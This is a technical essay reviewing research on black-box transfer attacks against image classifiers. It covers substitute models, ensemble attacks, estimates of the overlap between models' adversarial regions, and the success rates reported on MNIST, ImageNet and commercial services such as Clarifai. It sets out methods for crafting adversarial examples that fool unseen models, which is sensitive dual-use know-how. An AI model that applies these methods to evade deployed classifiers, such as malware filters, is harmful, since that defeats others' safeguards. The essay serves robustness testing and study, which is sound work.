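# How many substitute models a black-box transfer attack needs

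## What a transfer attack is, and two meanings of "enough"

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still label it correctly. Attackers can use such inputs to get malware past a filter, for example. Testers use them to find where a model fails before anyone relies on it.

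Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ its correct label and $r$ the change. "Slightly" means that the size of $r$, measured by a norm, is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $r$. Much of the work in this field uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, uses the same budget, following common practice.

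An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder.

An attacker who holds a copy of the model does not have to guess $r$. Every classifier of this kind has a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method uses this list once, and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

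$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead takes steps that lower the loss for the chosen label.

All this requires white-box access, which means that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can do neither. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that use the target's numerical scores, those that use only its labels, and those that have no contact with the target until the attacker submits the finished adversarial example. The last kind is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes $r$ on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target.

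An attack that fools the substitute model may still fail on the target. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet images on one classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on another, Inception v4. A one-step method fooled the substitute on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. Taking ten small steps fooled the substitute on every image but the target on only 22.8%. Their own variant, which carries a running sum of earlier gradients from step to step, also fooled the substitute on every image, and it fooled the target on 48.8%. They suggest that plain iteration finds small regions of error specific to the substitute. If so, adding a second substitute should help, because it is unlikely to have the same regions of error.

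### The first practical substitute attack

An attacker first needs a substitute model. Earlier experimenters had trained theirs on a large labelled dataset of their own. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target to label the data instead. They began with a handful of suitable inputs, asked the target for only the label of each, and trained a local network on the answers. They then doubled the set by making a new input from each old one, stepping in the direction in which the local network's output was most sensitive. They queried the target for the new labels, retrained, and repeated. After a few rounds, they used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples against the local network and sent them to the target.

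Their main target was a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network on whatever data a customer uploaded. Starting from 150 digit images, they got the target to misread 84.24% of their adversarial examples. Starting from 100 digits they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad, they reached 78.72%. The only query count they report for this attack is 6,400, which fits the 100-digit run because 100 doubled six times is 6,400, whereas 150 doubled six times is 9,600. Against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, they used a simpler substitute (logistic regression, which has no hidden layers) and needed only 800 queries to reach success rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

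These numbers are history, and flattering history at that. The images were small grey digits in ten classes. The budget was 0.3 of the full brightness range, nearly five times the usual ImageNet budget. The researchers had also uploaded the training data for all three targets through their own accounts, although they could not see how the services trained on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, point to this control over the data as a main difference from their own attack on a commercial classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) draws a similar line between the Google service that Papernot's group attacked, which customers train on their own data, and Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own much larger collection. Dong and colleagues thought the number of queries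 impractical at ImageNet scale. (They also write that the method needs the target's full confidence scores, which is a mistake.)

The MetaMind substitutes worked even though they were mediocre classifiers, with 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy on ordinary digits. A substitute needs to err on the same inputs as the target, and its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will. In tests against a target of their own, Papernot and colleagues tried eight network designs that differed from the target's. With a budget of 0.4, the success rate ranged from 43.48% to 65.95% depending on the design. They call the effect of design limited, and they report a narrower range, 72% to 80%, where the curves level off at large budgets. But an attacker with one substitute and an ordinary budget could lose twenty percentage points by choosing the wrong design. Their remedy was to train several substitutes and keep the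 best, and attacking several together came later.

### What an attacker needs and what a tester needs

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measure transfer from a model $f$ to a model $f'$ by counting the inputs on which a perturbation computed for $f$ changes the answer of $f'$. That gives one number for each pair of models. With several substitutes it helps to stay with a single input and consider every permitted perturbation of it. Define the vulnerable region of a model $f$ at input $x$ with label $y$ as

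$$V_f(x) = \{\, r : \|r\| \le \varepsilon,\; f(x+r) \ne y \,\}$$

$V_f(x)$ is the set of all changes $r$ within the budget that make the model err. For a targeted attack with chosen label $t$, the second condition becomes $f(x+r) = t$, which gives a subset of $V_f(x)$ that is usually far smaller.

An attacker needs one point in the target's region. Since they cannot see that region, they look where the regions of their substitutes intersect. This approach relies on the hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues state explicitly, that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The attacker has enough substitutes when a point from the intersection fools the target often enough for their purpose, regardless of how much of the target's region they have missed.

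A tester who wants to know all the ways the target fails needs the union of the failures that the substitutes reveal, and has enough substitutes when few failures remain outside that union. Coverage is the share of the target's failure region that the union contains. Even a tester who has the target's parameters can learn something from substitutes, because some defences flatten the target's gradients without removing its errors. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples crafted on the classifier succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples crafted on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time.

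A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the two aims can differ. Of 100 candidate perturbations of one image, 40 fool substitute A, 40 fool substitute B and 40 fool the target. Any two of these models have 20 of those perturbations in common. Of the 20 that fool both substitutes, 15 also fool the target.

| Where one looks | Candidates | Of these, fool the target | Success of a random pick | Coverage of the target's 40 |
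|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| Region of A | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Intersection of A and B | 20 | 15 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Union of A and B | 60 | 25 | 42% | 62.5% |

Adding B greatly improves the attacker's success rate, from 50% to 75%, but only modestly improves the tester's coverage, from 20 to 25 of the target's 40 failures. A had already revealed 15 of the 20 failures that B reveals, and the 15 that remain uncovered fool neither substitute. The tester also has to try 60 candidates on the target to find those 25 failures, which is hardly better than picking candidates at random.

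If every pairwise figure stays the same but only 8 of the 20 shared perturbations fool the target instead of 15, an attacker who uses only perturbations that fool both substitutes succeeds 40% of the time. That is worse than using A alone and no better than chance, even though coverage rises to 32 of 40. So you can't tell from transfer rates between pairs of models how much a second substitute helps. That depends on whether the substitutes share their errors with the target or only with each other. Adding a substitute can never shrink the union or enlarge the intersection, but this doesn't guarantee the attacker a better success rate. With enough dissimilar models, the intersection might contain no perturbations within the budget.

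Unlike in the example, a real attacker can't list the candidates and pick one at random, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Attackers instead follow gradients, which lead to some parts of a region far more readily than to others. Measured success rates therefore depend on the attack as well as on how much the regions overlap.

### One perturbation against several models

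To search the intersection by gradient, the attacker needs a single quantity to push on. An ensemble attack on $T$ substitutes $f_1, \dots, f_T$ with equal weights looks for

$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L\big(f_i(x+r), y\big)$$

or, in the targeted case, minimises the same average with $t$ in place of $y$. This version averages losses. The attacker can also average at an earlier stage. One option is to average the probabilities that the models give to each label and take the loss of the result, as Liu and colleagues did in the first ensemble attack. Another is to average the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Writing $p_i$ for the probabilities of model $i$ and $l_i$ for its logits, the three quantities for label $y$ are:

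- losses: $\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_i -\log p_i(y)$
- probabilities: $\;-\log\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i(y)\big)$
- logits: $\;-\log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i l_i\big)_y$

None of these is the intersection itself, because an average can look good even when the attack fails on one model. Liu and colleagues found that some of their targeted images failed on models in the ensemble.

*CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an iterated ensemble attack, states that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probabilities. The average of the losses is also easier to optimise because each model has a separate term.

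The choice between averaging the substitutes' probabilities and averaging their losses matters when the models disagree. Suppose a targeted attack has brought one substitute to 98% on the chosen label and left another at 2%. The averaged probability is 50%, for a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 1.97. Averaging probabilities weights each model's gradient in proportion to the probability that the model gives the label, so the model at 2% gets only 2% of the weight. In an untargeted attack, this weighting helps the attacker because the label is now the correct one, and the models that still get it right receive the most weight. On this reasoning, averaging losses suits targeted attacks and averaging probabilities suits untargeted ones.

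Measurements by Dong and colleagues fit the untargeted half of that. They held out each of four ImageNet classifiers in turn as the target and attacked the other three with equal weights, using three attack methods. Averaging probabilities beat averaging losses in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins, and averaging logits beat both in all 12. With Inception v3 as the target and the momentum attack, the success rates were 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses. The attack method mattered more than the averaging method. With logits and the same three substitutes, plain iteration reached 72.1% and the one-step method 45.7%.

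Equal weights are the simplest choice, and researchers have had trouble improving on them. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark only weakly supports their claim that equal weighting is suboptimal. They ran eight ensemble methods, most of them on the same four substitutes. Over the nine models and defences outside that set, the plain equal-weight attack averages 52.2%, and AdaEA, which adjusts the weights as it runs, averages 52.6%. Only More Bayesian Attack was clearly better, at 63.0%. It averages over many sampled variants of a model and does not adjust the weights.

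## How much of its vulnerable region one model shares with another

The more of the target's vulnerable region the first substitute shares, the less a second can add. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated this overlap by counting directions, because the regions have too many dimensions to compare point by point. Even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. For one image, they searched for perturbations that all fool a source model (the attacker's substitute) and all lie at right angles to one another, so that none is a slight variation on another. They then counted how many of these also fool the target.

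### Counting independent directions

Their method, Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace (GAAS), treats the loss as linear near the image $x$, so a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by about $g^\top r$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$. Suppose the loss has to rise by $\gamma$ before the model errs. The task is then to find as many orthogonal perturbations as possible with $\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon$ and $g^\top r \ge \gamma$.

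Write each perturbation as $r = \varepsilon u$, where $u$ has length 1. The condition becomes $\varepsilon\, g^\top u \ge \gamma$, or

$$g^\top u \ge \alpha \|g\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \|g\|}$$

So $\alpha$ is the smallest cosine that the angle between a direction and the gradient may have. The lemma behind the method gives the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that meet this condition in a space of $d$ dimensions:

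$$k = \min\left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d \right\}$$

The upper limit follows from the Pythagorean theorem. For orthogonal unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$, the squares of the products $g^\top u_i$ add up to at most $\|g\|^2$. Each square is at least $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. The limit can be reached by rotating $k$ perpendicular axes whose span contains $g$ until each makes the same angle with $g$, with cosine $1/\sqrt{k}$. In three dimensions, $g$ lies along the long diagonal of a cube, and the axes are the three edges that meet at one end of it.

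The number of directions allowed is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, so small changes in $\alpha$ matter. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.15 to 0.2 reduces the number from 44 to 25. Even at 0.2, a direction 78 degrees away from the gradient qualifies.

The paper prints the formula for $\alpha$ upside down, as $\varepsilon\|g\|/\gamma$. In the next sentence, the number of directions wrongly grows with the required rise in loss and shrinks as the budget grows. A larger budget can't reduce the number, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives the bound correctly, as $g^\top r \ge \varepsilon\|g\|/\sqrt{k}$. The error doesn't inflate the counts, because Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ and counted only the perturbations that the model actually misclassified.

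### How many directions transferred

The main experiments used the MNIST handwritten digits with an $L_2$ budget of 5. In one pair of models, both were fully connected networks, and the source was a shallower version of the target. The other pair were convolutional networks with different designs. The researchers also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span. The direction counts are averages per image.

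| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Of these, fool the target | Random points that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Of the source's directions, 56% transferred for the fully connected pair and 15% for the convolutional pair. Individual images varied widely around the averages, and the most vulnerable had over 200 directions on the fully connected source.

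DREBIN is a collection of Android apps that a model has to classify as malware or harmless. Each of its 1,000 features is either present or absent, so the researchers replaced orthogonal directions with non-overlapping groups of at most ten features to flip. On average, 42 groups fooled the source model and 22 of these also fooled the target, a share close to that for the fully connected digit networks.

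The share of directions that transfers also depends on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues tried searching only within the small zone around each image where the source model is exactly linear. This method found an average of only 2.58 directions per image, of which 0.45 transferred. When they used it to find a single perturbation per image, 17% of the perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for a plain step along the gradient.

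### Why random points did better than the directions

In the convolutional result, only 15% of the source's directions fool the target, but 63% of random points in the space they span do. The rates differ because the individual directions are the weakest perturbations in that space. In the lemma's construction, each direction has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the source's gradient, or about 0.26 for 15 directions. Each raises the source's loss by only the required amount, so a small difference between the models can keep it from fooling the target.

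Mixing the directions adds up the parts that point along the gradient, while the sideways parts partly cancel. An equal mixture of all $k$ points exactly along the gradient. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mixture typically has a cosine of about 0.87 with the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues give the length of their random points but not how they drew the weights. Presumably the weights were positive, because with random signs half of the mixtures would point away from the gradient and lower the loss, which is hard to reconcile with a 99% success rate. "Subspace" is therefore a loose word for what they found, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* uses "cone" instead.

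If this reading is correct, the 89% and 63% mostly reflect how well the source's gradient transfers. A single step along the gradient transferred 94% of the time between the fully connected networks and 69% between the convolutional ones, slightly more often than the random points did in each case. Random noise without this bias towards the gradient rarely causes a misclassification. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), at most 2.5% of ImageNet images were vulnerable to any of 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was ten times the length of a successful attack.

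### The missing half of the measurement

A tester wants to know coverage, the share of the target's directions that the source reveals. None of these figures measures it, and the 56% is the share of the source's directions that work on the target. Twenty-five shared directions would be most of the target's if it has 30 independent directions of its own, but only an eighth if it has 200. Measuring coverage would mean running GAAS on the target as well and trying the results on the source. Tramèr and colleagues report no such reverse count. They also never combined two sources, so their results don't show whether a second substitute would have found the directions that the first one missed.

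They argue that the more dimensions two adversarial subspaces have, the more likely they are to intersect, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) repeats the argument. Taken literally, the argument does not explain these results, because two 44-dimensional subspaces placed at random in a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at the origin. The networks must share directions for some other reason, and the obvious candidate is that they learned similar decision boundaries (the surfaces where a model's answer changes).

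### Boundary distances and the budget

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. They moved each test image in a straight line towards an adversarial example for the source model, in steps of 0.05, and recorded where each model's prediction changed. For a pair of neural networks, the source's prediction changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the average gap between the two boundaries along the line was 0.32. With an adversarially trained target, the average gap was 0.63.

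Even if the target's boundary always lay beyond the source's, a perturbation of about 1.96 would cross both on average, or 2.27 against the adversarially trained target. The budget was 5, enough to move the image far past both boundaries. Adversarial training had barely moved the boundary, which helps explain why an attack using a substitute model beat the white-box attack on Papernot and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier.

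The boundaries were also close together in other directions, such as from one image to the nearest image of another class. However, when the source model was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger. The researchers attribute this to their implementation, which trains a separate classifier for each digit. Whatever the cause, an attacker who chose that substitute would have had a worse attack.

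These distances show why an attacker with a larger budget can use fewer substitutes. If the boundaries lie 0.32 apart and the attacker can overshoot the nearest by 3, one substitute will usually be enough. The lemma also supports this. Since $k$ is roughly $(\varepsilon\|g\|/\gamma)^2$, halving the budget cuts the number of directions from 44 to 11.

A budget of 5 is large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of the brightness range, while the usual ImageNet budget allows about 6%. On these digits, 6% per pixel would give an $L_2$ length of about 1.76. That is just enough to cross the source's boundary on average, but not enough to reach a target's boundary 0.32 further out. Digits and photographs differ too much for this to predict anything about ImageNet, but it suggests that the MNIST results make one substitute look better than it would under a small budget.

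In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured a related trade-off between the number of dimensions an attacker can use and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ it needs. They tested models up to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and let the attacker change the image only within a randomly chosen subspace. Under an $L_2$ budget, success depended on $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the share of dimensions available, so an attacker confined to a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget of one that can use them all. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, it needs four times the budget. The attacks used the gradients of the model under attack, so the result supports the trade-off within one model but doesn't show whether it holds for transfer attacks.

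A larger budget does not always improve transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested ten networks of identical design that differed only in their random starting point, and reports that a larger budget strengthened the attack on the source without improving transfer. One possible reason is that these were targeted attacks. Moving further along the source's line will usually take the input out of the correct label's region on the target as well as the source, but not necessarily into the target's region for the label the attacker chose.

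### When transfer needs no substitute, and when it fails

For some tasks, an attacker doesn't need a substitute model. Using only the data, Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and shifted each digit along it, by an $L_2$ length of 4, towards the other class. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that such a shift will fool a model at least some of the time if the model's internal features largely preserve the shift's direction and its final layer relies on the difference between the classes. The convolutional network did not meet the condition on its features.

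The researchers built a counter-example to show that two accurate but fragile models don't always share adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image. In 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. The product of the two pixels was therefore negative for 3s and positive for 7s. A quadratic model can use this product to classify the images, but a linear model can't, because neither pixel is informative by itself.

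Both models remained easy to fool, but an ordinary gradient perturbation fooled only the linear model, and changing the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic one. To fool both, an attacker has to combine the two perturbations. An attacker could find the quadratic target's weakness with one quadratic substitute, but not with a hundred linear ones. The data are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

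Attacks on a network's internal activations are a less contrived example. Pixel perturbations could transfer among the ten networks of identical design, but *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found little or no evidence that activation perturbations did.

### Few measurements on larger models

Researchers have rarely measured overlap since, and they still rely heavily on the 2017 digit counts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, cite the 25-dimensional MNIST space as the quantitative evidence that models' adversarial subspaces overlap. Larger comparisons usually measure something else. For example, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers by how often attacks transfer between them.

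Large ImageNet models can also have many adversarial directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* extends GAAS to the $L_\infty$ norm and applies it to Inception v3 on 500 ImageNet photographs. For 30% of them, the search found more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions. On an adversarially trained version, at the larger perturbation budgets, it found no such direction for about 80% of photographs and at least 90 for most of the others. The researchers suspect this odd split arose because training had distorted the gradient that the method relies on. They examined each model alone, so these counts measure the size of a model's vulnerable region, not its overlap with another model's.

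In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models and compared the resulting perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, perturbations from ordinary models had an average cosine of 0.04 with one another, so they were nearly perpendicular, like the gradients Liu and colleagues found among ImageNet models. For models adversarially trained under an $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ budget, the averages were 0.23 and 0.24. The ordinary models may still share weaknesses, since directions nearly perpendicular to the gradient also fooled the digit networks.

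For three test images, Sitawarin and colleagues also found that about 15 dimensions captured 90% of the variance within each adversarially trained group. That is weaker evidence of a small shared space than it sounds, because each group supplied only 44 perturbations, which can't span more than 44 dimensions.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of overlap comes from models that predict brain responses to images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares whole subspaces of effective perturbations by the angles between them and finds that they differ from model to model. *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) finds the opposite in networks that remove noise from images, with similar regions across models around every image tested, but neither result settles how much classifiers' vulnerable regions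 overlap.

Some evidence also suggests that one model's vulnerable region can lie inside another's. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks transferred from a single public model. Training on attacks from an $L_2$ model gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from $L_\infty$ models, but training on attacks from an $L_\infty$ model gave little protection against those from $L_2$ models. They suggest that the $L_\infty$ attacks are in effect a subset of the $L_2$ ones. This evidence is indirect, because it shows what a defence learns and not where the regions lie. *The Data-Driven Transferable Adversarial Space* (Liu and Canu, 2024) also reports that the adversarial space learned from an ordinary model is a subset of the one learned from a robust model. If one substitute's region lies inside another's, a tester who wants the union can drop the model with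 the smaller region, and an attacker who wants the intersection can drop the model with the larger one.

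## Five ImageNet classifiers and what an ensemble added

In 2016, Liu and colleagues combined substitutes on ImageNet, which the later digit experiments did not do. They attacked each of five classifiers using one substitute at a time, then using the other four classifiers together.

Three of the five classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) belong to one family and differ mainly in depth. The other two are VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The researchers drew 100 test images at random from those that all five models classified correctly, so any later error came from the perturbation. For the targeted attacks, they chose each image's target label by hand, picking one far in meaning from the correct label, such as "sea lion" for a pug.

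They did not fix a perturbation budget. Their main attack ran an optimiser called Adam for 100 steps with no penalty on distance, and they controlled the size of the change through the step size. They report that size as the root mean square deviation (RMSD) over the $N$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x^*_i - x_i)^2}$$

For untargeted attacks from one substitute, the RMSD was about 23 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation within the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 16 can't have an RMSD above 16, so these attacks allowed much larger perturbations than most later ones.

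### One substitute was often enough for an untargeted attack

Every untargeted example fooled the model it came from. Between different models, 61% to 95% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair, with an average of 80%. GoogLeNet was the worst substitute, at 61% to 66% against the three ResNets. Using a substitute from the target's family made little difference. Examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 79% for examples from ResNet-101. Even examples made with a single step along the substitute's gradient transferred 75% to 93% of the time.

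Much of the attack's success on other models came from the large distortion. Random noise with the same RMSD fooled the models on 14% to 33% of images. When the researchers reduced the RMSD to between 1.2 and 1.6, their attack still fooled its own substitute every time but fooled other models at most 16% of the time.

The table compares single substitutes with the ensemble of the other four models. The ranges run from the worst single substitute to the best. For untargeted attacks, the RMSD was about 23 with one substitute and 17 with four. For targeted attacks, it was about 31 in both cases.

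| Target model | Untargeted, one substitute | Untargeted, four substitutes | Targeted, one substitute | Targeted, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 0–1% | 11% |

The untargeted ensemble attack did better than most single substitutes, and with less distortion. But against GoogLeNet, VGG-16 alone did as well as the ensemble, with 95% of images misclassified. (Liu and colleagues write that the target still classified at least 12% of images correctly in every single-substitute attack, but their own figure for this pair is 5%.) An attacker usually can't tell in advance which substitute will work best, so much of the ensemble's value here is that it protects against a bad choice.

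### Targeted attacks almost never transferred from one model

A targeted example nearly always received the chosen label from the substitute it was made on, but other models gave it that label at most 5% of the time. Increasing the distortion made little difference, with rates of 0% to 4% at an RMSD of 23 and 0% to 5% at 31. Even when the chosen label only had to be among the other model's top five predictions, the highest rate was 11%.

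With four substitutes and the same distortion, the rates rose to between 11% and 46%. Each percentage point is one image, so the differences among the three ResNets could be due to chance, but the increase over single substitutes is far too large for chance to explain. The choice of images may also matter, since *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports that transferability depends heavily on the individual image.

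The ensemble did best against the ResNets, each of which had two other ResNets among its four substitutes. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no substitutes from their own families, and three of the four models used against each were ResNets. Either substitutes from the same family helped, or VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are harder to attack.

Later results are consistent with both explanations. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used a stronger targeted attack and found that Inception v3, a descendant of GoogLeNet, was always a difficult target. Only 9.4% of examples transferred to it from ResNet-50 alone, compared with 85.5% from five substitutes that included two of its relatives. The second attack used more substitutes as well as closer relatives, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of relatives. With an ensemble that contained no similar architecture, Inception v3 was again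 the hardest target.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients, similar boundaries

The success of the untargeted attacks is surprising because the models' gradients were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports similar values of 0.016 and 0.002 for two pairs of models.

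These cosines are small, but most are several times larger than the absolute value of about 0.0026 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions. A long step also makes up for poor alignment. A step with an RMSD of 23 along the substitute's gradient moves the image by 0.2 to 0.9 along the target's gradient. Attacks computed directly on the target succeeded with perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6.

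Gradient alignment doesn't explain the differences between pairs. The gradients of GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have a cosine of 0.01 in both directions, but 89% of examples transferred from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet and only 61% the other way. GoogLeNet was also the model that random noise fooled most often, so it may be more fragile. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that gradient alignment did predict transfer well for small models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s.

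Liu and colleagues mapped where the models' answers change by altering one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. Each model gave the correct label only in a limited area around the original image, and the edges of the five areas nearly coincided. This fits the small gaps between boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues later measured on digits, and it helps explain why a large untargeted perturbation computed on one model often fools the others.

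VGG-16's area also had a small hole where the model misclassified the image, and none of the other models had this hole. An attack with a small distortion can end up in such a hole and fool only its own substitute. Liu and colleagues suggest this partly explains why their low-distortion examples failed to transfer.

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular label. Each model assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the plane, so most labels had no region there. This helps explain why a one-step targeted attack almost never produced the chosen label, even on its own substitute.

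The models partly agreed on the errors nearest the original image. For example, all three ResNets first mistook the fish for an orange. When an untargeted example from VGG-16 fooled two models, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. Farther from the original image, the labels differed from model to model, even among the ResNets. An attacker who wants a specific label can't rely on the errors that models share.

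*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that such differences arise because a perturbation works by combining many small effects on a model's internal features, which add up on the substitute but can cancel out on a model whose features are arranged differently. As the two models' feature arrangements became less similar, the share of attacks that transferred dropped from 98% to 33% and then to 5%.

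### How joint optimisation removes what is peculiar to one model

Perpendicular gradients don't prevent an attack on several models at once. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) points out that a step along the average of two perpendicular gradients affects both models but requires a larger perturbation. Some mixture of the two gradients will lower both models' confidence unless the gradients point in opposite directions.

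The same geometry shows what averaging does for transfer. Suppose that the gradients of $T$ substitutes and the target all have length 1, and that any two of them have cosine $c$. The sum of the substitutes' gradients then has these cosines with one substitute's gradient and with the target's:

$$\cos_{\text{substitute}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)c}{T}}, \qquad \cos_{\text{target}} = \frac{c\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)c}}$$

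With four substitutes and $c = 0.02$, the ensemble gradient's cosine with the target rises from 0.02 to 0.04, and its cosine with each substitute is about 0.51. As gradients are added, their shared part grows in proportion to the number of substitutes $T$, while the parts specific to each model partly cancel and grow only with $\sqrt{T}$. If the four gradients have equal length, the ensemble's gradient is about 60 degrees from each member's, rather than almost perpendicular as Liu and colleagues suggest.

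This better alignment can't explain most of the ensemble's advantage, because one step along the ensemble's gradient did much worse than the full attack. In untargeted attacks at an RMSD of about 17, one step fooled the held-out model on 77% to 81% of images, compared with 94% to 100% for 100 steps. In targeted attacks, one step produced the chosen label at most 1% of the time.

The repeated steps matter because the attack recomputes all four gradients after each change. At every step, Liu and colleagues calculated a separate Adam update for each substitute and added all four to the image. The updates reinforce each other when a pixel change raises the chosen label's probability on all four models, but if the change works on only one model, the other three updates may cancel it. Over 100 steps, the perturbation should therefore keep more of the changes that work on all the models and fewer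 of those that work on only one.

The plots fit this explanation. For the fish photograph, the researchers plotted another plane through a targeted perturbation computed on every model except ResNet-101. The regions where the four substitutes gave the chosen label lined up well. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. This plot covers only one image, and the same ensemble failed to produce the chosen label on ResNet-101 for 57 of the 100 images.

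Attacking four models together also makes the attack less likely to succeed on each of them. A targeted attack on one ResNet produced the chosen label on that model at least 98% of the time, but the ensemble attacks did so on their ResNet members only 68% to 90% of the time. The attack on the ensemble without GoogLeNet succeeded most often on its own members, at 83% to 99%, but had the lowest transfer rate, 11%. Success on three ResNets and VGG-16 was apparently a poor predictor of success on GoogLeNet.

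### The test on a commercial classifier

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service. They did not know its model or training data. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged by eye whether a returned label was close to the target label. For example, when the target label for an image of a pug was "sea lion", Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean".

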